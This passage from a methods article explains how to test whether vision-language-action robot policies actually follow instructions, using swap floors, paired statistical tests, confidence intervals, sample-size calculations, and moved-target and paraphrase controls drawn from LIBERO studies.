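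An agent can also follow part of an instruction, but the model includes only following and defaulting. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six VLAs in LIBERO-Object scenes by requesting an object other than the one in the scene's own task, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location for the scene's own task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, although it was now somewhere else.

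Both groups usually failed to reach the requested object, but their swap floors would differ. The first three agents would keep completing the original task, so their swap floor would be high and their margin small. Agents that go to the requested object's old location leave the original target alone, so their swap floor falls and their margin grows. The instruction affects where these agents go without getting them to the requested object, and the margin over the swap floor can't distinguish that from success.

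### What to report for each suite and task

Testers should report a margin with the two scores used to calculate it and the name of the floor. For each suite, they should publish the success rate under the correct instruction, the calculated blind floor with the value of c they used, and the score under unreadable text. For swapped instructions, they should report success rates on both the original task and the requested one. The table gives these numbers, in percent, for π0.5 in two suites, with c set to 0.98.

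| Quantity | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Success, correct instruction | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Calculated blind floor | 9.8 | 98 |
| Success, empty instruction | 10.2 | 56.6 |
| Swapped instruction: original task | 0 | 69.5 |
| Swapped instruction: requested task | 97 | 11.5 |

The success rates under the correct instruction are practically the same, but the other four rows show two very different situations. The figures come from several studies, with the swap results for LIBERO-Goal taken from Grant and colleagues and from Xie and Alanwar, and those for LIBERO-Object from Jiang and colleagues. A tester should obtain all the figures from one agent and the same starting states, since π0.5's results under swapped instructions vary widely between studies.

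Per-task results show defaults that an average hides. OpenVLA-OFT completed 61 to 64% of LIBERO-Spatial with unreadable instructions, but Xie and Alanwar found an all-or-nothing pattern across tasks, so the average describes hardly any of them. In a multi-goal suite, the task an agent does by default will have a high score with unreadable instructions and a margin near zero, even if the agent follows every instruction it can read. The tester should name that task and not count its small margin as evidence that the agent ignores language.

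Averages over suites can hide differences between agents too. X-VLA and π0.5 completed similar shares of the requested tasks in LIBERO-CF on average, 13.8% and 13.2%. But X-VLA completed 47.6% in CF-Long and 3.2% in CF-Spatial, while π0.5 completed 15.8% and 24.4%. A user who wants a robot for longer tasks would therefore choose X-VLA, while one who wants it to pick up objects that were only background during training would choose π0.5.

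## How many episodes the comparison needs

A margin is the difference between two measured rates, and both would change slightly if the tester reran the episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the margin, how the tester pairs the runs, and whether the conclusion applies only to the tested tasks or also to similar ones.

### Pairing the two instructions

In a paired design, the tester runs the correct and the wrong instruction from the same starting state with the same random seed, and scores both runs on the original task. Suppose an agent produces these results from 100 starting states:

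| | Completed under the wrong instruction | Not completed under the wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Completed under the correct instruction | 68 | 22 |
| Not completed under the correct instruction | 2 | 8 |

In 100 pairs of runs, the agent completes the task 90 times under the correct instruction and 70 times under the wrong one, a margin of 20 points. The margin depends only on the 24 discordant pairs, in which the two runs end differently. The agent succeeds only under the correct instruction in 22 of these pairs and only under the wrong one in 2, so the margin is (22 − 2) / 100.

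Pairing reduces noise because some starting states are difficult whatever the instruction is, and that difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two scores as Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). If both scores have the same variance, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. In a wrong-instruction control, an agent that ignores its instructions tends to fail from the same states in both runs, so pairing removes much of the noise. An agent that follows instructions perfectly never completes the original task under the wrong instruction, so its second score is constant and pairing does not reduce the variance.

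Two runs with the same seed still diverge, because once the arm moves differently, the random numbers apply to different situations. Averaging several runs of each pair reduces this noise. For a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the paired standard error, the typical size of the random error, at about 4 points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaged ones.

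On a real robot, an operator has to rebuild each scene by hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute compares policies by running each one 50 times per task on hardware or 200 times in simulation. The runs are in random order within each starting condition, and the operator does not know which policy is running. A tester can randomise the order of the instructions in the same way. If the operator reads out the instruction, the person who scores the video can still be blind to it.

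### An interval for one rate

The usual 95% interval for a rate p over n episodes is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It fails at the extremes, because zero successes give an interval of zero width. Edwin Wilson proposed a better one in 1927, in *Probable inference, the law of succession, and statistical inference*:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. With zero successes, the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²). For 100 episodes, this is 3.84 / 103.84, or 3.7%, which is why Li and colleagues report 0 to 4% for policies that followed every instruction in 0 of 100 states. An agent with a true rate of 3.7% would still produce no successes in 100 episodes about one time in 43. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an upper limit of 28% for zero successes in ten trials. For 500 episodes, the limit is 0.8%. A tester who measures a swap floor of zero should therefore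 publish the number of episodes with it.

Rates in the middle of the range take more episodes to estimate precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, warns that ten episodes per task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points.

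### An interval and a test for the margin

Let f be the number of pairs completed only under the correct instruction and g the number completed only under the wrong one. The simplest standard error for the margin is √(f + g − (f − g)²/n) / n. In the example, it is √(24 − 4) / 100, or 4.5 points, and the interval runs from 11.2 to 28.8 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 5.5 points.

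This formula breaks down for large margins. If an agent completes the task in 98 of 100 runs under the correct instruction and in none under the wrong one, the interval runs from 95.3 to 100.7 points, which is impossible. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, tested ten methods. One that performed well starts from the Wilson interval for each rate:

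lower limit = d − √(a₁² − 2φa₁b₂ + b₂²)

upper limit = d + √(b₁² − 2φb₁a₂ + a₂²)

Here d is the margin. For the correct instruction, a₁ and b₁ are the distances from the measured rate to its lower and upper Wilson limits, and a₂ and b₂ are the same distances for the wrong instruction. φ is the correlation between the two outcomes, with a small correction. In the example, φ is (68 × 8 − 22 × 2 − 100/2) / √(90 × 10 × 70 × 30), or 0.33. The Wilson intervals are 82.6 to 94.5% for the correct instruction and 60.4 to 78.1% for the wrong one, and the interval for the margin is 11.0 to 29.2 points. For the agent with 98 successes on the correct instruction and none on the wrong one, the margin's interval is 91.8 to 99.4 points.

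McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the margin could be zero. If the instruction made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would then be 2 × (1 + 24 + 276) / 2²⁴, or about 0.00004.

When results are closer, their statistical significance can depend on which version of the McNemar test is used. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares two policies and reports 19 improvements and eight regressions. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.036. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version detects real differences more often than the exact one. The tester should choose the version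 before running the episodes.

A margin that does not differ significantly from zero may still be large. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does not treat an interval containing zero as evidence that two conditions are alike, because it set no limit in advance for what counts as alike. A tester who wants to show that the instruction hardly matters should set such a limit, perhaps 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. OpenVLA-OFT completed 492 of 500 LIBERO-Object episodes with the instruction and 491 without it. Even if no starting state failed in both conditions, the simple formula gives an interval from −1.4 to 1.8 points, well inside that limit.

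### Pairs needed for a 5-point and a 20-point margin

*McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

n = [z₁ × √D + z₂ × √(D − δ²)]² / δ²

Here δ is the margin to detect and D is the expected share of discordant pairs. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. Power is the probability of detecting a margin that exists, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The table gives the number of independent pairs needed. D cannot be smaller than the margin, so two rows have no entry for a 20-point margin.

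| Discordant pairs, D | 5 points, 80% power | 5 points, 90% power | 20 points, 80% power | 20 points, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 206 | – | – |
| 10% | 312 | 417 | – | – |
| 20% | 626 | 837 | 37 | 49 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 1,678 | 77 | 101 |

D depends on the two rates and on how often the agent fails from the same states. If the rates are 98% and 93% and the failures are unrelated, D is 8.7%, and a 5-point margin needs 272 pairs for 80% power. With rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, D is about 50%, and the same margin needs nearly 1,600 pairs. A small pilot run gives a better estimate of D than a guess. NIVEDI asks users of its *Sample Size Calculator* to state the source of their value, since this is the input people most often guess badly.

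*Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an unpaired test needs about 356 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%. A paired test would need 155 pairs if 20% of them were discordant. If the outcomes within each pair were unrelated, it would need 359 pairs, about as many trials per policy as the unpaired test.

Testers should not run an ordinary significance test after every few episodes and stop when the result becomes significant, because each check raises the chance of a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential method for comparing robot policies that allows repeated checks and can reduce the number of trials.

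### When 500 episodes count as ten

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on LIBERO tasks after changing the robot's cameras, controller or other hardware. Across 168,000 episodes, treating every episode as independent gave an interval of 76.5 to 76.9% for the average success rate. Treating tasks as the independent units gave 74.2 to 78.9%, about twelve times wider.

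Suppose a tester runs 500 episodes with swapped instructions, 50 in each of ten scenes, with a different task in each scene. The agent ignores the new instruction and completes the original task every time in one scene, and never in the other nine. The swap floor is 10%, but its standard error depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Assumption | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| All 500 episodes are independent | 1.3 |
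| The ten tasks are a sample from a wider set | 10 |
| The ten tasks are the only ones of interest | Close to 0 |

Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. If the tasks are a sample from a larger set, there are only ten scores, one of 100% and nine of 0%. Their standard deviation is 31.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 31.6/√10, or 10 points. An interval of two standard errors either side of the mean would extend below zero, so it is better to treat the tasks as ten trials with one success, which gives a Wilson interval of 2 to 40%. If the tester cares only about these ten tasks, repeating the test should give almost the same 10%, because each task gives the same result every time.

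More episodes per task would not reduce the 10-point error. Miller splits the variance of an average into two parts, one from the choice of test questions and one from variation in the answers to each question. Repetition reduces only the second part, which is zero here. For DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, he found that the standard error tripled when he treated passages as the independent units. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported for typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

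The tester should treat tasks as fixed, and resample starting states within each task, when the conclusion is about those tasks alone, such as whether a new training method raises the margin on LIBERO-Goal. If the conclusion extends to untested tasks, such as whether a robot will follow instructions in other kitchens, the tasks should count as sampled. This gives a wider interval, but even that may be too narrow because designers rarely draw tasks at random from any defined set.

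The sample size should count whatever the conclusion generalizes to. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects, not runs, for claims about unseen objects. Claims about new scenes require counting scenes, and LIBERO-Goal has only one, so no number of episodes there would show how an agent behaves in another scene. Its ten task scores are also not independent, because an agent that always turns on the stove matches exactly one of the ten requests.

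Published intervals often use the episode as the unit of analysis. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) pools the 500 episodes of each LIBERO suite and resamples them individually. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) also pools tasks, but notes that the pooled outcomes are not strictly independent draws from one distribution. Pooling tends to make the interval slightly too wide if the tasks are fixed, but can make it far too narrow if they are a sample from a larger set.

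### Calculating with tasks as the unit

Cui and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap. They draw ten tasks at random from the suite's ten, allowing repeats, keep all 50 episodes of each, and recalculate the result. After 5,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a margin, each draw must include a drawn task's runs under both instructions. When they instead drew tasks separately for each model, the share of draws in which π0.5 ranked first on one suite fell from 99% to 83%.

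Cui and colleagues caution that this method's accuracy is unknown with as few as ten tasks. A sign-flip test is a useful check. Its p-value is how often randomly flipping the signs of the task margins would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. If all ten margins are positive, the p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. With five tasks, it cannot fall below 0.06, however many episodes the tester runs.

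Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty without making a paired comparison much less certain. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement*, two policies differed by 0.47 points on LIBERO. Resampling starting scenes gave an interval of 0.12 to 0.82, and resampling tasks gave 0.07 to 0.98. A wrong-instruction margin may vary much more between tasks than the difference between those policies did, since it can be near zero for the agent's default task and near 100 points for the others.

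When pairs from the same task are correlated, the tester multiplies the number of independent pairs required by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per task and ρ is the correlation between their differences. Detecting a 5-point margin with 80% power takes 312 independent pairs if 10% of pairs are discordant. If ρ is 0.1, the tester needs about 1,840 pairs at 50 per task (37 tasks), or 593 at 10 per task (60 tasks). Using more tasks therefore reduces the number of episodes by about two-thirds.

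### Choosing the swaps before seeing the results

Ten tasks in a shared scene give 90 ordered pairs of original and replacement instructions. The order matters because an agent that always turns on the stove will seem to follow instructions when the tester replaces "put the bowl on the plate" with "turn on the stove", but not when the tester makes the opposite change. Running all 90 pairs from five starting states, as Xie and Alanwar did, is practical in simulation.

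When it is not, the tester can arrange the tasks in a circle in random order and give each task the next one's instruction. Every task then appears once as the original and once as the replacement. Repeating this with the instruction two places ahead, then three, gives 30 pairs. The pairs still share tasks, so the tester should not count them as independent.

Testing only one swap per scene can mislead. The two LIBERO agents that Li and colleagues tested followed almost every swap between familiar target positions but few other swaps. A tester who used only one kind of swap could have reported either nearly perfect instruction following or almost none.

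A tester who reports only the lowest of several wrong-instruction results can overstate the margin through chance alone. Suppose nine wrong instructions all have a true floor of 10%, and the tester runs each 50 times. The lowest result will average about 4%, so reporting only that one would overstate the margin by about 6 points on average. The tester should fix the list of swaps in advance and report the average over all of them. If a swap unexpectedly looks interesting, the tester can run new episodes to measure it without this bias.

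Testing each task separately creates a similar problem. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Cui and colleagues use Holm's correction, which for ten tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Noise in the floor

The margin is imprecise if the floor is poorly measured, even when the success rate is precise. If the tester runs 500 episodes with the correct instruction and only 50 with the wrong one, and the success rates are 98% and 10%, the standard errors are 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty in the margin comes from the floor. Pairing avoids this imbalance because it requires equal numbers of episodes.

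The only sampling error in a calculated blind floor comes from the estimate of competence, c. If c is estimated at 95% from 100 attempts, its uncertainty is about 4.3 points either way. The floor's uncertainty is a tenth of that, about 0.4 points, when a scene has ten equally frequent goals, and the full 4.3 points when it has only one task.

A floor from an agent trained without instructions also varies with the training run. Running more test episodes measures that agent's score more precisely, but does not show what another agent trained in the same way would score. The uncertainty in a small margin should therefore include the spread of scores between agents trained with different random seeds.

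## What a large margin leaves open

When several tasks share a starting scene, a large margin shows that the instruction determines which behaviour the agent carries out. π0.5 completed 97% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal, so the instruction almost certainly determined its behaviour there. But all of those instructions were training sentences, and π0.5 had been trained on all of the tasks in the same scene. It could have reached 97% by interpreting the words of each instruction or by memorising which of ten movements goes with each of ten sentences. To find out which, the tester has to do more than swap one trained instruction for another.

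### The sentence as a label for a routine

An agent that has memorised ten routines only needs to tell ten sentences apart. It could treat "put the bowl on the plate" as a single label, like the "Task 5" labels that worked as well as sentences in LIBERO-Long. A tester can check this by using familiar words to request something new in a familiar scene.

Hou and Zhao wrote 59 such tasks for their LangGap benchmark by keeping LIBERO's layouts and changing one part of the request. They ran π0.5 for 20 episodes on each new task and each of the 40 original tasks. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original episodes and 21.4% of the new ones.

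| What changed | New tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| The destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| The description of which bowl to move | 5 | 11.0 |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

In LIBERO-Goal, the suite with the near-perfect swap results, π0.5 completed 97% of the original episodes and 30% of the episodes for nine new tasks. A tester who had run only the swaps would not have expected this drop.

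The successes were also uneven. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 episodes, the top drawer in six and the bottom drawer in none. One of LIBERO-Goal's training tasks involves the middle drawer, so the middle-drawer successes may come from repeating a trained routine in a new layout. Hou and Zhao similarly interpret the successes on changed objects as cases where the new instruction happened to match a training pattern.

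Hou and Zhao conclude too much from the 0% on changed destinations when they say that π0.5 almost completely ignores the words for a destination. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" differ only in the destination, and π0.5 could not have completed 97% of the LIBERO-Goal swaps if it had confused them. Destination words evidently work in sentences it was trained on and fail in new ones, as they would if π0.5 treated each whole sentence as a label. Lack of skill may also have contributed to the 0%. Hou and Zhao counted only completed tasks, so their results do not show whether π0.5 took the bowl to the old destination or dropped it on the way to the new one.

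They then added demonstrations of some of the new tasks and retrained the agent. The table shows its success rate, in percent, on the new tasks it was trained on.

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75 | 90 |
| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| 5 new, 40 original | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | 16 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

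The abstract describes the first result as a gain from 0 to 90%, although the measured starting rate was 3.75%. The 90% represents nine successes in ten episodes, so its 95% interval runs from about 60 to 98%. Hou and Zhao attribute the gain to memorisation rather than understanding. They did not test this version of the agent on any other task, so it may have learned to do the new task in that layout regardless of the instruction. Giving it the layout's original instruction would have shown whether it had learned this.

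With more tasks, the gains mostly disappeared, even though the tester requested only tasks that the agent had trained on. Average practice per task also fell, because the four larger runs all lasted 200,000 steps. If the steps were split equally, each task got about 33,000 in the run with six tasks and 4,400 in the run with 45. Less practice per task could explain part of the fall in success from 28% to 4%. It does not easily explain the run with 16 new tasks, where success was only 6.2% even though each task got about 12,500 steps and three times as many demonstrations as in the six-task run.

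The two agents trained on the most tasks had success rates of 22.8% and 20.4% on all 59 new tasks, including those without demonstrations, compared with 21.4% before the extra training. Learning some new requests therefore did not help with the others. An agent that had learned what "on the stove" means should have been able to apply it to other objects.

Hou and Zhao also ran π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, which completed 3 to 9% of the new tasks. These low scores may come from a poor setup, because the same agents completed only 38 to 48% of the original tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 94% for π0.

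### An agent that remembers where things stand

Suppose a third agent in the test kitchen has learned a position for each object name and moves to that position without checking what is there. When told to put the bowl on the stove, it reaches for the bowl's usual place and carries the bowl to the stove's usual place. When told to open the cabinet, it does that instead. Its margin is as large as that of an agent that looks for the bowl, because a wrong-instruction control leaves every object where it was. To detect this, the tester has to keep the instruction the same and move the bowl.

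*Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes such a moved-target control on six VLAs in five LIBERO-Object scenes. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in the scene, then recorded where the gripper first closed. The table also covers their other test, in which they requested a different object that was away from its training position. All figures are percentages of episodes.

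| Agent | Target moved: closed at its old place | Target moved: closed on the target | New request: closed at the place for the scene's own task | New request: closed at the requested object's old place | New request: closed on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
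| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

When the target moved, the first five agents almost always went to its old place. The familiar scene and the object's name both pointed there, so that result alone does not show which one the agents followed. The new request separates the two explanations. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA followed the scene, while π0 and π0-FAST followed the object's name, as the third kitchen agent would. The researchers call it an instruction shortcut when the name sends the arm to an object's old place.

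An agent with an instruction shortcut passes a wrong-instruction control whenever the requested objects are in their usual places, as they always are in LIBERO-Goal. In Xie and Alanwar's test, an OpenVLA-OFT agent trained on all four suites completed 98% of the LIBERO-Goal swaps, so it could tell the ten requests apart almost perfectly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested the same kind of agent on the LIBERO-Goal scene with the bowl, the cream cheese or the wine bottle moved and its old place left empty. But the agent closed its gripper on the moved object in at most 5% of episodes, even when the object had moved less than 20 cm.

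The conclusion can depend on how far the target moves. In the same LIBERO-Goal test, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the target in every episode when the target had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% of episodes at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond 30 cm. A tester who tried only short distances would have concluded that π0.5 finds objects by sight. The researchers suggest that π0.5 uses what it sees near the gripper to refine a movement, but seldom to redirect the arm across the table.

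The tester should also record completions, since π0.5 reached every target within 20 cm but completed only 47.5% of those tasks. The new position should not be one where other tasks' targets stood in training. In two of the five LIBERO-Object scenes, the exchange put the requested object in such a position, and 14 of π0.5's 42 reaches occurred there. An agent that often goes to that position could have reached the object without looking for it, so the researchers also report a stricter count that excludes those 14.

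Passing a moved-target control does not show that an agent follows instructions. If the second kitchen agent recognises the bowl by sight, it will find the bowl anywhere and put it on the plate, whatever the tester says. Testers therefore need to use both controls, and some episodes should combine a new request with a moved target.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved target, which raises the question of whether it knew where the object was in the other episodes. Its network divides the images, the instruction and the planned movement into small units called tokens. Each token takes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can measure how much each one draws from the rest. When the researchers moved the wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new location rose from 0 to 30%. In π0 and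 π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle.

The instruction can reach the tokens for π0.5's planned movement directly or through image tokens that already carry information from it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested each route by blocking the other in 200 moved-target episodes. By the stricter count, π0.5 reached the target 29 times with both routes open, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the image route blocked.

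The route through the image therefore helps π0.5 find the object, while the direct route tends to send the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Neither ordinary success rates nor a wrong-instruction control with every object in its usual place can reveal the conflict between the routes.

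The researchers used the two routes to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step in generating a movement, they replaced the network's prediction v with

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change the route through the image makes to the prediction, and v_d is the change the direct route makes. Over all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved targets, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks of the four suites, it fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the weights partly on episodes they also used for testing. On episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used to choose the weights, the success rate rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

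Strengthening an agent's response to the instruction can increase the margin and still make the agent worse at finding what the user asked for. Fang and colleagues' method enlarges everything the instruction contributes, so it strengthens both routes. Without the method, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 21 of 50 episodes. With it, π0.5 reached the soup in only 5, and in most of the others it closed its gripper on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

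### Two sentences for one arrangement

People describe the same goal in different ways, and an agent may respond to only some of those descriptions. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three world-action models (Cosmos3 Nano, Cosmos3 Edge and FLUX 3 Action) in four RoboLab scenes. They wrote three instructions for each of 12 goals and ran each model on every instruction from the same eight starting states, for a total of 864 episodes.

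For one goal, the direct instruction was "Place the mustard bottle on the table to the right of the raisin box." The other two told the robot to move the mustard bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" (the target-first version) or "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle" (the reference-first version). All three name the same object to move and the same final position.

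An episode counted as a stable placement if the requested arrangement held for one second with the object at rest and out of the gripper. The rate of stable placements was 12.2 percentage points higher with target-first than with reference-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4 points). This difference understates the effect on goals that required action, because three of the 12 goals were already true at the start and counted as successes under every wording. On the other nine, the models reached the goal in 74 of 216 episodes with direct wording, 62 with target-first and 31 with reference-first.

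An average over goals can completely hide the effect of wording. In the scene with a cube and a bowl, the models succeeded in 35 of 96 episodes with each of the two longer wordings. But when the cube had to go to the left of the bowl, they succeeded in eight of 24 episodes with the target-first wording and four with the reference-first wording. When the cube had to go behind the bowl, the counts were one and seven. At least one of those seven successes is not evidence of understanding, because the robot moved the bowl forward and left the cube where it was.

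Part of the problem may arise before the robot moves. Abbas and colleagues gave ten of the goals as text to the language model inside each policy and asked which object should move and where. FLUX's language model interpreted all ten target-first instructions correctly but only four of the reference-first ones. It reversed the relation in the other six. It took the reference-first mustard instruction to mean that the mustard should go to the left of the box. The mustard starts on the left, so a robot acting on that reading could leave it there. Together, the three models achieved this goal in 20 of 24 episodes with the target-first wording and in two with the reference-first wording.

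Nano's successes on the nine goals fell from 28 to 14 with the reference-first wording, and misreading the text cannot explain the whole drop. Its language model interpreted all 20 of these instructions correctly when it received only text, and misinterpreted only two when it also received images. Nano may interpret the sentence correctly and still fail to turn it into the right movement, perhaps because robot training data seldom contain such sentences.

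A wrong-instruction control that uses only training sentences cannot detect an agent that has merely memorised them. The control changes the meaning of the request and checks that the behaviour changes too, so an agent that has memorised ten sentences can pass. The same agent can fail a paraphrase control, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Both controls are needed, because an agent that ignores its instructions passes the paraphrase control and is caught only by the wrong-instruction control.

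The sentences that Abbas and colleagues wrote also allow a stricter swap. The target-first instruction for putting the mustard on the left uses the same words as the reference-first instruction for putting it on the right, but in a different order. An agent that only recognises the objects and the word "left" would do the same thing for both. LIBERO-Goal does not test whether an agent uses word order, since π0.5 completed 94.8% of the tasks even when Zhan and colleagues shuffled the words of the instruction.

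A paraphrase control needs to be scored as carefully as the other controls. Averaged over scenes and wordings, the robots achieved the correct placement at some point in 43.2% of episodes, but only 21.8% of episodes ended with it, because the robots often disturbed an arrangement they had made. The tester should therefore check which object moved and whether it stayed in place. The wordings must also mean the same thing. In the bowl scene, the reference-first version asked only for one bowl to support the other, while the simulator required one to sit inside the other. Without that scene, the gap between the two wordings was 10.7 points.

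### What the network encodes and what the arm does

An agent's network can register a request that the agent doesn't carry out, so internal evidence that it registered the request doesn't settle whether the agent follows instructions. Jiang and colleagues examined agents that mostly kept going to the original object after the instruction named another. They trained linear probes on the network activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at the words of the instruction, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly.

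This shows that the network had not lost the object's name by the layers the researchers examined, but it does not show much more. In LIBERO-Object, the instructions differ only in the name of the object, and the researchers took the activity from the positions where those words enter the network. The probe therefore had to distinguish only ten short phrases. It was just as accurate on the models before they were trained on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues note that a probe shows that information is accessible, not that the policy uses it.

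Their second method, the layerwise action lens, comes closer to behaviour. A network usually produces a movement only after its last layer. The lens applies that final output stage to each earlier layer, which gives a rough prediction of the movement at every stage of the calculation. The researchers then measured how far each prediction moved when they changed the instruction:

D = (1/d) × ‖â_changed − â_original‖²

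Each â is a list of d predicted action values, so D is the average squared difference between the two lists.

D measures the size of a shift but not its direction. If the instruction requests milk instead of the usual ketchup, a 2 cm shift towards the milk gives the same D as a 2 cm shift away from it. Random sentences usually gave the largest D, so taking D as a measure of obedience would imply that the agents obey random sentences best, even though most of those sentences request nothing the robot could do.

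The third analysis estimated how much each kind of input contributes, through attention, to the movement. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9% in LIBERO, about 1.7% in RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues regard these shares as weak and offer them as part of the explanation for the failures. But π0.5 follows nearly every swap in LIBERO-Goal and few in LIBERO-Object. If the narrow LIBERO range covers all four suites, as it appears to, the instruction's share does not distinguish these two suites.

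The measure may also attribute some of the instruction's influence to the image. If an image token carries information from the word "milk" and then affects the movement, its contribution counts as visual. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, this indirect route led π0.5 to moved objects, while the direct route from instruction to movement pulled it towards their old locations. A larger direct share could therefore mean a stronger shortcut.

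Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot picks that up. BBQ sauce may be an unusual case, because *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that its name did not draw π0.5's attention to the right object, whereas the names of several other groceries did. Even for those groceries, the arm often went elsewhere.

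Finally, the researchers examined how training on the robot tasks had reorganised the network. Before that training, π0.5's activity for different instructions grouped mainly by the requested object. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This fits the behaviour, but they do not claim it causes the failures.

An agent is sensitive to an instruction if something about the agent changes when the instruction changes, and obedient if it does what the new instruction requests. An agent cannot obey two different requests without being sensitive to the difference, but it can be sensitive without obeying either. π0 is sensitive, for example, because a new object name sends its arm to another part of the table, but it picks up the wrong object there. Evidence of sensitivity, from probes or from a lower score on the original task, can therefore rule out that an agent ignores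 the text completely, but only completed requests can show obedience.

Experiments that change the network's activity and then run the robot are more informative than probes. Blocking a route in π0.5 changed which object the arm reached. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also cites an experiment by Swann and colleagues, who copied the activity of π0.5's image tokens from a run with another instruction and could redirect the arm to the other target. Both experiments still relied on the arm's behavior as evidence.

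### Four controls that separate the cases

The table shows how five simplified agents would perform on four controls. All five agents have enough motor skill for the tasks, and an agent passes if it does what the instruction requests. A "new request" combines familiar words into a task the agent never practised. Each control changes one thing and leaves the rest as in training. Real agents often mix these patterns, as π0.5 does, so a tester should report pass rates.

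| Agent | Swapped training instruction | New request | Moved target | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the scene's usual object by sight, whatever the instruction | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Matches a whole sentence to a fixed movement | Passes if it practised that task in that scene | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Goes to the named object's usual place | Passes if the object is there | Passes if the objects are in their usual places | Fails | Passes |
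| Looks for the named object but misreads unfamiliar wording | Passes | Passes if the wording is familiar | Passes | Fails |
| Understands the request and looks for the object | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
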